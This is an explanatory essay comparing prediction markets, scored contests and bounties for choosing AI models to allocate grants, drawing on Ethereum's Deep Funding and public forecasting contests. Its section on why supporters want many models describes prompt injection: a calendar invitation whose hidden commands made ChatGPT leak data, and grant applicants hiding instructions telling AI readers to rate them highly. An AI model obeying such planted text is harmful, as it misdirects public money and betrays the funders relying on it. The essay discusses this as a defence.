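# Using markets to select among competing AI models for public decisions

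## What is being chosen, and how a market, a contest or a bounty would choose it

An allocative decision divides something limited, such as grant money or school places, among people with a claim on it. Public bodies make thousands of these decisions, usually through reviewers or panels who read each case. AI models can now read and rank the same cases in hours, but different models give different rankings, so a public body has to choose which model to use. It turned to a model because it had too few people to review every case, so it also has too few to check every answer. One proposal is to make the models compete. A jury judges a small sample of the cases, and a prediction market, a scored contest or a bounty scheme uses those verdicts to choose a model.

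The shortage is real. In September 2026, Britain's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), announced that it aims to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, while some of its calls draw very high numbers of applications. Later that month, Times Higher Education reported that a network with UKRI support had used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity call before any person saw them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). The funder La Caixa is more cautious. It uses language models to identify proposals with little chance, and people then quickly check the rejections, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026).

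To compare the methods, suppose a foundation receives 1,000 applications and can fund about 200, but its jury has time to read only 50. Three builders offer models, A, B and C, and each model estimates the probability that the jury would approve each application. The foundation picks the 50 at random and keeps secret which ones it picked. It will fund the 200 applications with the highest probabilities, so its choice of model determines the outcome for 950 applications that no juror has read.

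### A prediction market on the jury's verdicts

In a prediction market, people trade claims whose payout depends on a later fact or verdict, so the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson describes such markets as suited to topics where people can determine the truth later. Grants fit that description badly, because nothing that happens afterwards will show that a rejected project deserved the money. The foundation therefore settles its market on the jury's decision.

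For each application, the operator issues two tokens. YES pays £1 if the jury approves the application, and NO pays £1 if the jury rejects it. Suppose YES trades at 60p and model A estimates an 80% chance of approval. A's builder buys YES because, if A is right, each token has an 80% chance of gaining 40p and a 20% chance of losing 60p, an average gain of 20p. The buying pushes the price up towards 80p, unless the builders of B and C sell.

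The difficulty is how to settle the markets on the 950 applications that never reach the jury. In *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, the online arbitration company Kleros describes a small trial it ran, in which traders predicted how its chief technology officer would rate 16 films. He was to watch only five, and the markets on the other 11 would settle at a neutral value, with no profit or loss. If the foundation's market worked the same way, each trade would have a one in twenty chance of counting. The average gain would fall from 20p to 1p, and the trader's stake would be tied up until the market settled.

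*Deep Funding* describes a way round this. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta designed it for a programme of the same name on the Ethereum blockchain, in which models compete to predict how a jury would value open-source projects. In the foundation's case, £1 would buy a bundle of 1,000 claims, one for each application. A claim pays 2p if its application is among the 50 the jury draws and nothing otherwise, so the whole bundle always pays £1. The holder can split any claim into a YES part and a NO part and sell whichever looks overpriced, so £1 can back an opinion on every application at once. Traders don't know which 50 will be drawn, so they have to price all 1,000 carefully.

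All of this depends on the random draw. In the film trial, only one of the five films was picked at random. Three were the traders' favourites and the judge chose the other, so a film that traders had priced too low was unlikely to get the viewing that would have corrected its price.

In a market of this kind, the foundation funds by price and doesn't choose a single winning model. Each builder's influence on prices is proportional to the money behind its model, which grows with good forecasts and shrinks with bad ones. A foundation that wants a single winner can run a decision market, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option and the prices determine which option is chosen. Kleros traces the idea to a 2000 proposal by Hanson. Here there would be three markets, one for each model, in which traders forecast what share of the model's grants a jury would approve if the foundation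 adopted it. If the prices for A, B and C were 71p, 66p and 62p, the foundation would adopt A and refund the trades on B and C.

### A contest scored on the 50

A contest ranks models by a fixed score and gives prizes to the best. Each builder hands in a file of 1,000 probabilities before the deadline, and the organiser compares each file with the 50 verdicts. No one needs to stake money.

The choice then depends on the score, and a bad score rewards builders for submitting figures they do not believe. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) calls a rule proper if the penalty a forecaster expects is lowest when they state the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Strictness matters because a rule that gives everyone zero whatever happens is also proper, as *Algorithmic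 Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes.

The best-known example is the Brier score. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the verdict, with an approval counted as 1 and a rejection as 0. If a forecaster believes the chance of approval is *p* but states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. For a believed chance of 0.7, the figures are as follows.

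| Stated probability | Brier penalty if approved | Brier penalty if rejected | Average Brier penalty | Average penalty if the gap is not squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Squaring the error means that a builder who believes the chance of approval is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. Without squaring, the builder does best by claiming certainty, and the foundation can't tell a likely approval from a sure one.

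The same arithmetic can be used to score a baseline, a simple method that a winning model must beat to be worth using. If the jury approves 10 of its 50 applications, a file with 0.2 in every row has an average penalty of 0.16. If A scores 0.13, B 0.14 and C 0.17, then C does worse than this baseline. The baseline still cannot help the foundation choose whom to fund, because it gives every application the same probability.

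A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts when each forecaster's reward follows the score, but contests usually reward only the top forecasters, which weakens that incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event, which one of them thinks is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead states a probability above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest run by Kaggle, a data science platform, said he did something similar by modelling what his rivals would submit and then searching for the entry most likely to win a prize. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that the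 distortion grows as the number of questions falls, so 50 questions may be too few to avoid it.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without chance can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. Their design for many events holds a lottery for each event, with odds that depend on the forecasters' proper scores, and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty. Honesty is the best strategy in this design only if news about one event would not change a forecaster's view of another. Fifty verdicts from one jury probably violate that condition, since a builder who learned that the jury had rejected one theoretical project would expect it to reject the next.

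To show contestants how they are doing, the foundation might use 20 of the 50 verdicts for a public leaderboard during the contest. It would keep the other 30 as held-out data, secret until the end, and use them to decide the final ranking. The 30 are held out because a builder who can submit repeatedly will find small changes that raise the score on the 20, and some of those changes will match only accidents of those 20 verdicts. This is called overfitting, and Kaggle ranks models on an undisclosed test set for the same reason. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contestant duemelin called overfitting the biggest risk in a competition with "noisy, subjective data". The drawback of holding out verdicts is that the final ranking rests on only 30 cases.

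### A bounty for each proven error

A bounty is a payment for a specified result. The foundation could publish A's 1,000 provisional decisions and offer £500 to anyone who shows that one of them is wrong. Suppose someone, quite possibly B's builder, reports that A rejected an application after misreading the budget. If the jury reviews the report and agrees, the foundation pays that person £500 and corrects the decision.

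Under a bounty, the jury uses its 50 readings on cases where someone suspects a fault, which helps it find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. If it upholds twelve claims against model A and seven against model B, A might be worse, or more people might have looked for faults in A. To choose between models this way, the foundation would have to offer the same money for faults in each and hope that people search equally hard, or set a limit on serious errors and drop any model that exceeds it. It would also have to define in advance what counts as an error, because it is easy to prove that a model misread a budget but not that one project deserved the money more than another.

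Yeung and colleagues' market includes something close to a bounty, except that challengers pay instead of being paid. Anyone who thinks a project's weight (its share of the credit or money) is wrong can pay for the jury to evaluate it. Yeung and colleagues expect few people to do so, because the threat of an evaluation should be enough to discourage manipulation.

### Picking one model or blending several

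The foundation does not have to rely on the winning model alone, whichever method it uses. *Deep funding*, a description of the Ethereum programme by Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source work, allows for either a single winning model or an ensemble of the best.

A blend is attractive because its Brier penalty is lower than the average of its members' penalties whenever the members disagree. Say A, B and C give one application 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the foundation uses the average, 0.7. If the jury approves, the blend's penalty is 0.09, while the three models' penalties average 0.117. If the jury rejects, the figures are 0.49 and 0.517. The best single model may still beat the blend, but the foundation has only 50 verdicts to identify that model.

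How much averaging several models' scores helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes, because averaging does not remove an error they all share. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tested several language models on old Swedish fellowship proposals and found that averaging across them seemed to improve agreement with the human reviewers, but the improvement was slight and not statistically significant. The models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another and 0.22 with the reviewers (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation).

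### Predicting the jury, deciding well, and saying what "well" means

All three methods measure agreement with a jury. Which model best predicts the jury is a factual question that 50 verdicts can partly answer. Thelwall and colleagues studied a similar question using 2,267 real applications to two British research councils. Their best model had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. It was a medium-sized open model that could run inside the funder's secure system, and it saw only two sections of each application. A stronger model with the full text might do better.

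A model that came that close to the reviewers' judgments would still not have shown that it chooses good projects. The reviewers barely agreed with each other, and Thelwall and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for determining which of them was right. Results would not reliably show which projects were good choices either, since a sensible vaccine project can fail because of unforeseen side effects.

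In Yeung and colleagues' notation, a project has a true weight *w*, which nobody can measure, and the jury's estimate of it is off by an expected bias *b*. A trader who knows both will push the price to *w* + *b*. Their remedy is to hide who the jurors are, so that traders cannot predict the bias and have to aim for *w*. That should work against the quirks of particular jurors, but it seems unlikely to work against a bias that any likely jury would share. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe one such bias. A panel can reasonably judge a study of a widely used English-language system, with data and early results in hand, more feasible than a study of AI-driven news in a little-spoken language for which no data exist yet. If panels keep doing so, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, and the model that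 best predicts such panels will have learned the same preference.

Whether the habit is a fault depends on what the money is for, and someone must have the right to decide that. Gasquez, in *Deep Funding*, sees people's work shifting from designing procedures to specifying what "good allocation" looks like, with any mechanism free to compete to deliver it. In the foundation's case, a line in the jury's instructions about neglected fields could decide whether A or B wins. A model's accuracy does not give anyone the right to write that line, or oblige applicants to accept a machine's refusal. CRANE, the network behind the cybersecurity call, promised to reassess every application after a backlash against non-human review, as Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

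There are roughly three positions on how to choose a model. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants an open market to which anyone can contribute a model, with a human jury evaluating the entries. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported that he proposed this as an alternative to a single AI allocator, which applicants would try to trick into giving them all the money. Supporters of scored contests and bounties want models to compete without trading, under a sponsor who sets the score, the prize and what counts as an error. Others would leave the choice to accountable officials, who may test models but keep the decision with humans. UKRI is close to this third position, since it plans to compare AI conclusions with its own past decisions before going further. Supporters of markets and supporters of contests disagree about whether staking money adds information that a score would miss or mostly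 lets interested parties influence the result. Both groups disagree with the third about whether a model that predicts a jury's decisions on 50 cases should decide the other 950, and about who should answer to an applicant the model has wrongly turned down.

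## The case for an open market of models checked by a jury

### From futarchy to info finance

The idea began as a plan for reforming national government. Hanson, in *Futarchy*, argues that democracies often adopt harmful policies that informed people already had good reasons to oppose. He doesn't think putting those people in charge would help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He proposes instead that we "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", as he put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare and manage its calculation after the fact. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise that measure, and a proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly implied that it would do so.

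This is a decision market with two options, passing the proposal and rejecting it. Suppose a welfare index trades at 104 in the market that assumes the proposal passes and at 101 in the other. The proposal therefore passes, and bets in the first market settle when officials publish the index.

Hanson trusts speculators because anyone who notices a bias in a market's price can make money by trading on it. People who know they lack expertise stay out, and people who wrongly think they have it lose money until they stop. He points to Florida orange juice futures, which improved on government weather forecasts, and to betting markets that consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. He accepts that markets have faults, such as mispriced long shots when trading is expensive.

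Vitalik Buterin wrote about futarchy as early as 2014. In *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024), he argued that election betting was only the first application of a broader idea. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which the designer starts with a fact that someone wants to know and then builds a market to get it from the participants. The bettors trade to make money, but anyone can read the price for free.

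Most such facts are too minor to attract human traders. Few people would spend an afternoon working out whether a code library deserves $300 or $400, but an AI model could answer thousands of such questions cheaply. BeInCrypto reported in November 2024 that Buterin expected AI to help info finance most in what he called "millions of mini-markets" for decisions that individually matter little. By February 2026, according to HODL FM's *Vitalik Buterin Ethereum's Role in AI Interactions*, he was arguing more broadly that limited human attention had held back prediction markets and similar mechanisms, and that language models remove that limit.

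Buterin proposed Deep Funding in December 2024. In February 2025 he summed up the general approach as using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. People carefully judge a few cases, and the models that best match those judgments distribute the money across all the cases, according to Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*.

Deep Funding departs from Hanson's plan by letting a jury's opinion settle the bets, so traders bet on the jurors' values as well as on facts about software. Hanson keeps values and facts separate by having representatives say publicly what they want before anyone bets, and then using a measured outcome to settle the bets. His evidence comes from orange juice and printer markets that public facts settled, so it supports Deep Funding only indirectly.

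### Why supporters want many models

The argument against relying on one model is largely about security. In September 2025 Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, described how a calendar invitation containing hidden commands could trick ChatGPT into revealing a user's private data. Buterin replied that people applying for grants from an AI would likewise plant jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) "in as many places as they can", according to *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (Richardson, 2025). He proposed an open market instead, in which anyone could trigger a spot-check of a model by a jury. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* adds that language models would assist the jurors.

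Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in its documents telling any AI reader to rate it highly. If the funder uses a single model and the trick works, the applicant gets the money. In a market, the trick might fool builder A's model, which then bids the applicant's weight up from 2% to 10%. Builder B's and C's models still put the weight at 2%, so they sell to A's model at the inflated price. If the jury also decides on 2%, A loses money and has a reason to fix its model, while B and C profit.

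The protection works only if B and C aren't fooled too. If all three builders use the same underlying language model, one hidden instruction could fool them all, leaving nobody to sell. An open market lets builders use different models but can't make them do so.

Open entry is also meant to keep power from concentrating. The Ethereum Foundation's lead on AI and public goods argued this in *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* (2025), using a hypothetical company with a single AI system trained on its executives' data. Employees must satisfy the system to be promoted, and they need a core team's permission to change it. If any team could submit a model instead, the executives would use whichever models best matched the decisions they still made by hand. The post compares this to being able to walk away from a vegetable seller who raises prices.

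Yeung and colleagues add two practical reasons for preferring a market to a contest. A contest requires a weight for every project, whereas a trader who understands only cryptography libraries can trade in those and ignore the rest. A contestant can also enter several versions of a model under different names and collect a prize if one does well by luck, but traders gain nothing by splitting the same stake across several accounts. However, a builder without money has little influence on market prices. Seer, the company that runs the market platform, partly addresses this by giving trading credits to builders who do well. Builders keep any profit, and if they lose, they return only what is left of the credits.

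Supporters also want to apply scarce human judgment to more cases. Yeung and colleagues complain that in one round run by another funder, an analytics dashboard called Grow the Pie received as much money as Protocol Guild, which represents the developers of Ethereum's core software. They think equal funding might be acceptable for small one-off grants but not for millions of dollars in recurring funding. *Distilled Human Judgment* compares the method to a teacher grading 100 of her 1,000 assignments, then letting the model whose grades were closest to hers grade the rest.

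The post also presents this as a way of aligning AI with its operators. It uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. But the contest measures how accurately a model predicts an executive's decisions, and a model can do that without trying to help. Matching past decisions also doesn't show how the model would behave once it had power over new ones. The method gives some evidence that a model understands its operator's preferences, which is useful but much less than alignment.

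A winning model might also be useful after its round ends. Gitcoin once held a contest to predict how much each project would receive in one of its funding rounds. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* argues that the winner could estimate allocations for later rounds, or provide an alternative list of allocations if fake accounts had corrupted the original vote. The second use works only if the contest had clean data, because a model scored against corrupted totals may win by predicting the corruption.

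Finally, supporters argue that a market rewards people for countering attempts to cheat. Gitcoin's usual method, quadratic funding, adds more matching money to projects with many separate donors, so projects can gain by inventing donors. Real donors also lose nothing by choosing badly. Mehta, Lesaege and Allan Niemerg operate Deep Funding's largest round, part of Gitcoin's 24th series of grants, GG24. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they argue that when a project inflates its own weight, anyone who bets against it profits. They accept that the method has higher overheads, since someone must lock up money for trading and pay to attract model builders.

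They want losers to accept the result as citizens accept an election won by someone they voted against. The comparison is a little generous to Deep Funding, because every citizen has a vote, while a project that loses money in Deep Funding had no vote as such, though its developers could have traded or offered to serve as evaluators.

### From a juror's comparison to a project's weight

Deep Funding pays repositories, the online folders that hold a piece of software's code. Most of them rely on other repositories, known as dependencies. Organisers first draw a graph with Ethereum at the top, arrows from Ethereum to its core projects, and further arrows from each core project to its dependencies. The money then moves down the graph in three levels:

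- **Level 1** gives each core project a weight, its share of the credit for Ethereum. These weights sum to 1.
- **Level 2** gives each core project an originality score, the share of its credit that it keeps for its own work. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the Brave browser might score 0.2, because its developers built it from Google's Chromium code, and that the programming language Solidity might score 0.8.
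- **Level 3** divides the remainder among the project's dependencies, again with weights that sum to 1.

In the operators' example, go-ethereum, a program for running the Ethereum network, has a weight of 0.10 and would receive $35,000 from a pool of $350,000. With an originality score of 0.80, it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency with a weight of 0.20 at the third level would get $1,400 of that. The weight of 0.10 is only illustrative. When the operators wrote, go-ethereum's weight in the market was 3.1%, which would give it about $10,850 before it passed on a share to its dependencies.

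Few people could say what share of Ethereum's credit belongs to go-ethereum. Jurors therefore compare two projects at a time, saying which is worth more and how many times more. A model assigns a weight to every project, and the organisers compare the juror's ratio with the ratio of the model's weights for the same two projects.

The trial's contest scored the gap between the logarithms of the two ratios and squared it. If a model gives projects A and B the weights *w*_A and *w*_B, and a juror says A is worth *m* times B, the error is

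(ln(*w*_A / *w*_B) − ln *m*)²

Suppose the model gives A 0.10 and B 0.05, which implies A is worth twice as much as B. The juror says A is worth four times as much. The error is (ln 2 − ln 4)² = (0.693 − 1.386)², or about 0.48. The organisers add up the errors across the jury's comparisons, and the model with the lowest total wins.

Because the error is calculated with logarithms, it depends on the factor by which the model's ratio is wrong, not on the size of the amounts. A model that had given A eight times as much as B would also have scored 0.48, because it would have been wrong by a factor of two in the other direction. If the model had given A 0.0010 and B 0.0005, its error would have been the same, even though far less money was at stake.

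GG24's contest uses a different score, calculated in two steps. The organisers first turn the comparisons into one set of jury weights, which is difficult because jurors contradict themselves and one another. Suppose jurors say that A is worth 4 times B, B is worth 3 times C, and A is worth 6 times C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times C, so no weights can satisfy all three. Minimising the squared errors in logarithms spreads the disagreement evenly, and the ratios become about 3.2, 2.4 and 7.6. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.69 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.09 for C.

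The organisers' one change to that calculation is to use a Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalises large ones only linearly. This gives a juror who types 1,000 instead of 10 much less influence on everyone else's weights.

In the second step, the contest adds up the absolute differences between a model's weights and the jury's, as several entrants explain in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. A model that submitted 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 in the example above would score 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. Half of that, 4%, is the share of the money that the model would have sent to different projects than the jury. This score suits a funder better than the trial's score, because a mistake on a large project costs more than a mistake on a tiny one.

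It also brings back the problem with unsquared gaps. Suppose a builder thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the jury will give a project 0.01 and a one-third chance that it will give 0.07. Ignoring the rule that weights sum to 1, the builder minimizes expected error by submitting 0.01, which gives an expected error of 0.02. Submitting the average, 0.03, gives 0.027. A contest with this score will tend to underrate projects that have a small chance of impressing the jury.

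### How the tokens pay

The market version uses the same jury weights but replaces the prize with tokens. At the first level, Yeung and colleagues give each core project a token that pays the jury's final weight in dollars, so a weight of 0.05 pays 5 cents. A trader who expects that result will buy at 3 cents and gain 2 cents per token if the jury agrees. A trader who thinks 3 cents is too high can pay $1 for one token of every project, sell the overpriced one and keep the others. Because the weights sum to 1, the full set is always worth $1 at settlement, and the prices can serve directly as funding weights.

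Yeung and colleagues expect these prices to be steadier than the verdicts that settle them. A small jury's weights depend heavily on chance, such as which jurors saw which pairs. Traders can't predict these chance effects, so they should price a project at the average of the verdicts the jury might give. That average would still include any bias the jurors share.

Originality is a single score for each project, so its market works differently. It has two tokens, UP and DOWN. UP pays the originality score and DOWN pays 1 minus the score, so together they always pay 1.

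Suppose a project wants to keep all its funding and buys its own UP token until the price reaches 1.00. Evaluators then judge its originality to be 0.80. Each UP token pays 80 cents, so the project loses 20 cents on every token it bought at 1.00. Each DOWN token pays 20 cents, so a trader who bought one for 5 cents quadruples their money. This is the operators' main example of how a cheater's losses reward the traders who correct the price. But the project was also trying to win a larger grant, so its market losses alone don't show that cheating would be a bad investment.

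The second and third levels cover far more questions than a jury can answer, so those markets pay out only if evaluators assess the project. They work like the foundation's market, where one dollar buys a bundle of claims on every project.

Such a market depends on choosing projects for evaluation at random. But Yeung and colleagues also allow paid evaluations and evaluations of projects whose prices have moved a lot, and Buterin would let anyone trigger a spot-check. Suppose a group of projects look identical to traders, but evaluators would score half of them at 0.8 and half at 0.6. With random selection, UP should trade at 0.7. If challengers can identify the weaker projects and pay to have only those evaluated, UP pays out only on projects that score 0.6, so traders will price the whole group at about 0.6. The stronger projects then have to pass on more of their money than they should.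 Checks that anyone can trigger may deter cheating, but organisers would probably need to keep them separate from the random sample that settles the bets.

### The trial and the GG24 round

According to *Distilled Human Judgment*, the first pilot covered 34 core projects and their dependencies, about 4,300 repositories in all, with 50 to 70 jurors. Buterin had committed more than $170,000 for the repositories, and a blend of the most accurate models was to divide the money among them. A further $30,000 would go to the models' builders in proportion to their share of the blend, so the builder of a model that made up 30% of it would earn $9,000.

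The operators report on a smaller trial in late 2025. Expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 repositories, and the operators used these to test a contest and a market side by side. The contest attracted 30 entries, and the winning model's predictions determined how funds were divided among the 45 repositories through Drips, a payment service. In the market, ten builders traded with a subsidy. Five made a profit and three made a small loss.

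The operators took this as good news. It shows that some builders could predict the jury better than the opening prices did, but not whether the market or the contest worked better. Both used the same verdicts, so the operators could have compared the accuracy of the final prices with that of the winning model, but they reported only profits and losses.

For GG24, they combined the two. The winning model from the trial helped decide which 98 projects made the final list, and market prices would then determine each project's share of $350,000.

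| Step | Who or what decided | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over from the trial | Operators, with no further checks | 44 |
| New candidates | Open call, plus experts' suggestions | 201 |
| First cut of the new candidates | The trial's winning model | 80 |
| Second cut | Operators, removing inactive projects and apps | 53 |
| Deep Funding's own repository | Operators | 1 |
| **Total admitted (44 + 53 + 1)** | | **98** |

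GG24 relied on a single AI model to screen candidates, and the model rejected 121 of the 201. This was probably the most consequential decision in the round, because a rejected project could receive nothing as a core project and never had a market that could correct a mistake. The model had won an open contest by predicting comparisons among 45 established repositories, and the new candidates may have been quite different.

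The same model set the opening prices for the 98. At the third level, the opening prices came from a system Niemerg built and describes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026). An AI agent searched each project's code for the dependencies it really used, which reduced 13,099 candidate pairs of project and dependency to 5,314. A language model then compared dependencies two at a time, arguing for each before choosing one and estimating how many times more it was worth. Niemerg notes that good opening prices would give reasonable results even if few people traded. That is a sensible precaution, but it also means that if trading were light, whichever model set the opening prices would mostly determine where the money went.

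People kept control of the verdicts. Anyone with an Ethereum Name Service name (a readable label for an Ethereum account) could submit evaluations, and a committee of three, including Mehta, would accept only those with strong reasoning. The operators acknowledged that this committee holds significant power and asked for advice on its design. By their update, they had about 500 evaluations from 50 people.

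Alongside the market, the organisers ran a new contest in which builders had to publish an account of their method to be eligible for any prize, according to the opening post of *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. This rule was meant to keep the models open to inspection. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* (2026) reported that Buterin thought the programme's basic approach was right but that it needed structural changes.

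It is unclear whether GG24's Deep Funding money has been paid out. The quadratic funding part of the series had distributed its money by 13 November 2025, according to Gitcoin. The Deep Funding operators planned to publish the evaluations, settle the traders' bets and fix each project's share after the next series, GG25, had finished. The contest for the first level closed on 19 June 2026, and an entrant in third place wrote afterwards that the final ranking was still to come. Later that year, a contributor from Kleros wrote in the present tense that the markets "allocate $350k" and did not mention a settlement or a payment, in a discussion of *Prediction Markets Community Hub*, a proposal for the Ethereum conference Devcon.

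## The case for scored contests and bounties, and what public ones have delivered

### The same data and the same score

Scored contests are attractive mainly because they test every model on the same data with the same metric, which machine-learning researchers call the common task method. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that the results are hard to explain away. Critics can't attribute the best entry's success to overfitting, because the organiser scored it on data that no team had seen, and they can't blame poor results across all entries on one team's lack of skill. An inaccurate market price is harder to interpret, since the traders may have lacked information, money or interest.

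Entrants also need no capital, so a student's entry is scored the same way as a bank's. The US National Institute of Justice, the Department of Justice's research arm, attracted more than 70 teams to a 2021 contest on predicting which parolees would be arrested again. It argued that corrections departments often lack the resources to study their own records, and that open data brings in people who would never have gained access through a formal research partnership. Open entry doesn't guarantee a variety of entrants, though. The contest had a separate student category, but the official results list one student entry in the first round and none in the second.

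Supporters also value the record a contest leaves. Salganik and colleagues required every team to submit its code with a written explanation and to agree to publish both. An auditor can rerun such a contest and get the same ranking. If a rejected applicant asks the foundation why it uses model A, it can point to a rule it published beforehand and a score that anyone can check.

These are strong arguments for trusting a contest's scores, but a public body also needs a baseline to judge whether the winner is worth using. For example, a contest might ask for predictions of which families will be evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* puts the eviction rate in one well-known dataset at 6%. A model that gives every family a 6% chance can't distinguish between families, yet its average Brier penalty is about 0.056, which looks excellent on a scale where 0 is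 perfect.

### Winners against simple models

That dataset comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues ran from March to August 2017. The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly from interviews and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the carer took job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families. The organisers split the other half between a public leaderboard and held-out data.

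Entries were scored by R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A model no better than the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Among valid entries from 160 teams, the best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

For comparison, the organisers built a model with only four variables, chosen by an expert. These were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all recorded at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. This model was only slightly worse than the winning models and better than many of the entries.

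The average error also doesn't show which families the models got wrong. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for families where the event happened and small for families where it didn't. An agency using such a model to direct help would miss many of the families it wanted to reach. Combining the entries didn't make the predictions accurate either, because the entries were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

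Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked whether those six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. Using the same study, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another. The median R² was 0.03. Their baseline, a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome, was even simpler than the one in 2017, and the median gain over it was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes, the selection process picked a model that scored worse than the baseline, even though the baseline was among the candidates.

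The researchers also found that a model can beat a baseline by a wide margin just because the baseline is poor. For the child's measured height at 15, the chosen model had an R² of 0.62, while a baseline that used only the child's sex had 0.33. When the researchers added height at age nine, relative to other children, the baseline also reached 0.62.

These results don't prove that a model would be bad at predicting a grant jury's decisions. The researchers used standard methods and left out newer ones designed for tables of data. Forecasting a child's life six years ahead is also probably harder than predicting what a jury will think of a document that the model can read too. But Salganik and colleagues' advice still applies. Before adopting a complex model, policymakers should check that it is accurate enough for the decision, that it beats simple models and experts, and that any gain justifies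 the money and effort needed to build and understand it.

The recidivism contest gave a somewhat better result. The National Institute of Justice supplied records on more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and entrants estimated each person's chance of arrest for a new crime in the first, second and third years. The prizes totalled $723,000, according to *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the American Civil Liberties Union and its New York affiliate. The accuracy prizes used the Brier score, under which an estimate of 50% for everyone scores 0.25.

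*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022), the Institute's own comparison, also included models that used only averages. The simplest predicted the overall rearrest rate for everyone, and others used the rate for people of the same race, sex or age group. The last column below shows by what proportion the winner's error was lower than that of the best of these models.

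| Group and year | Everyone gets the average rate | Best demographic model | Best entry | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 10% |
| Men, year 2 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17% |
| Men, year 3 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9% |
| Women, year 1 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 10% |
| Women, year 2 | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 18% |
| Women, year 3 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11% |

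The winners beat these baselines every time, but a demographic model ignores a person's criminal record, which any parole office would look at first. For a tougher comparison, Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, fitted an ordinary linear regression to nine facts, including age, prior arrests and years in prison. It scored about 0.192 or 0.193 for the first year, with men and women together. Weighting the contest's first-year scores by the number of men and women gives about 0.188 for the best entries and 0.208 for the best demographic models. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the simple regression seems to have achieved about three quarters of the winners' improvement over the demographic models.

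Georgia's parole department already gave each person a risk score, and the contest data included it as a variable. That score would have been the most useful baseline, but White and colleagues compared the winners with chance and demographic averages, so their figures don't show how much Georgia would gain by switching to a winning model.

### When the baseline is a guess

Gitcoin held the contest closest to a grant decision during its 23rd series of grants, GG23, in spring 2025. Applications closed on 31 March and donations opened on 2 April, which left model builders 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided. Gitcoin and an Ethereum Foundation team put up $10,000 in prizes, less than 1% of the grant money, and builders submitted eleven models in time.

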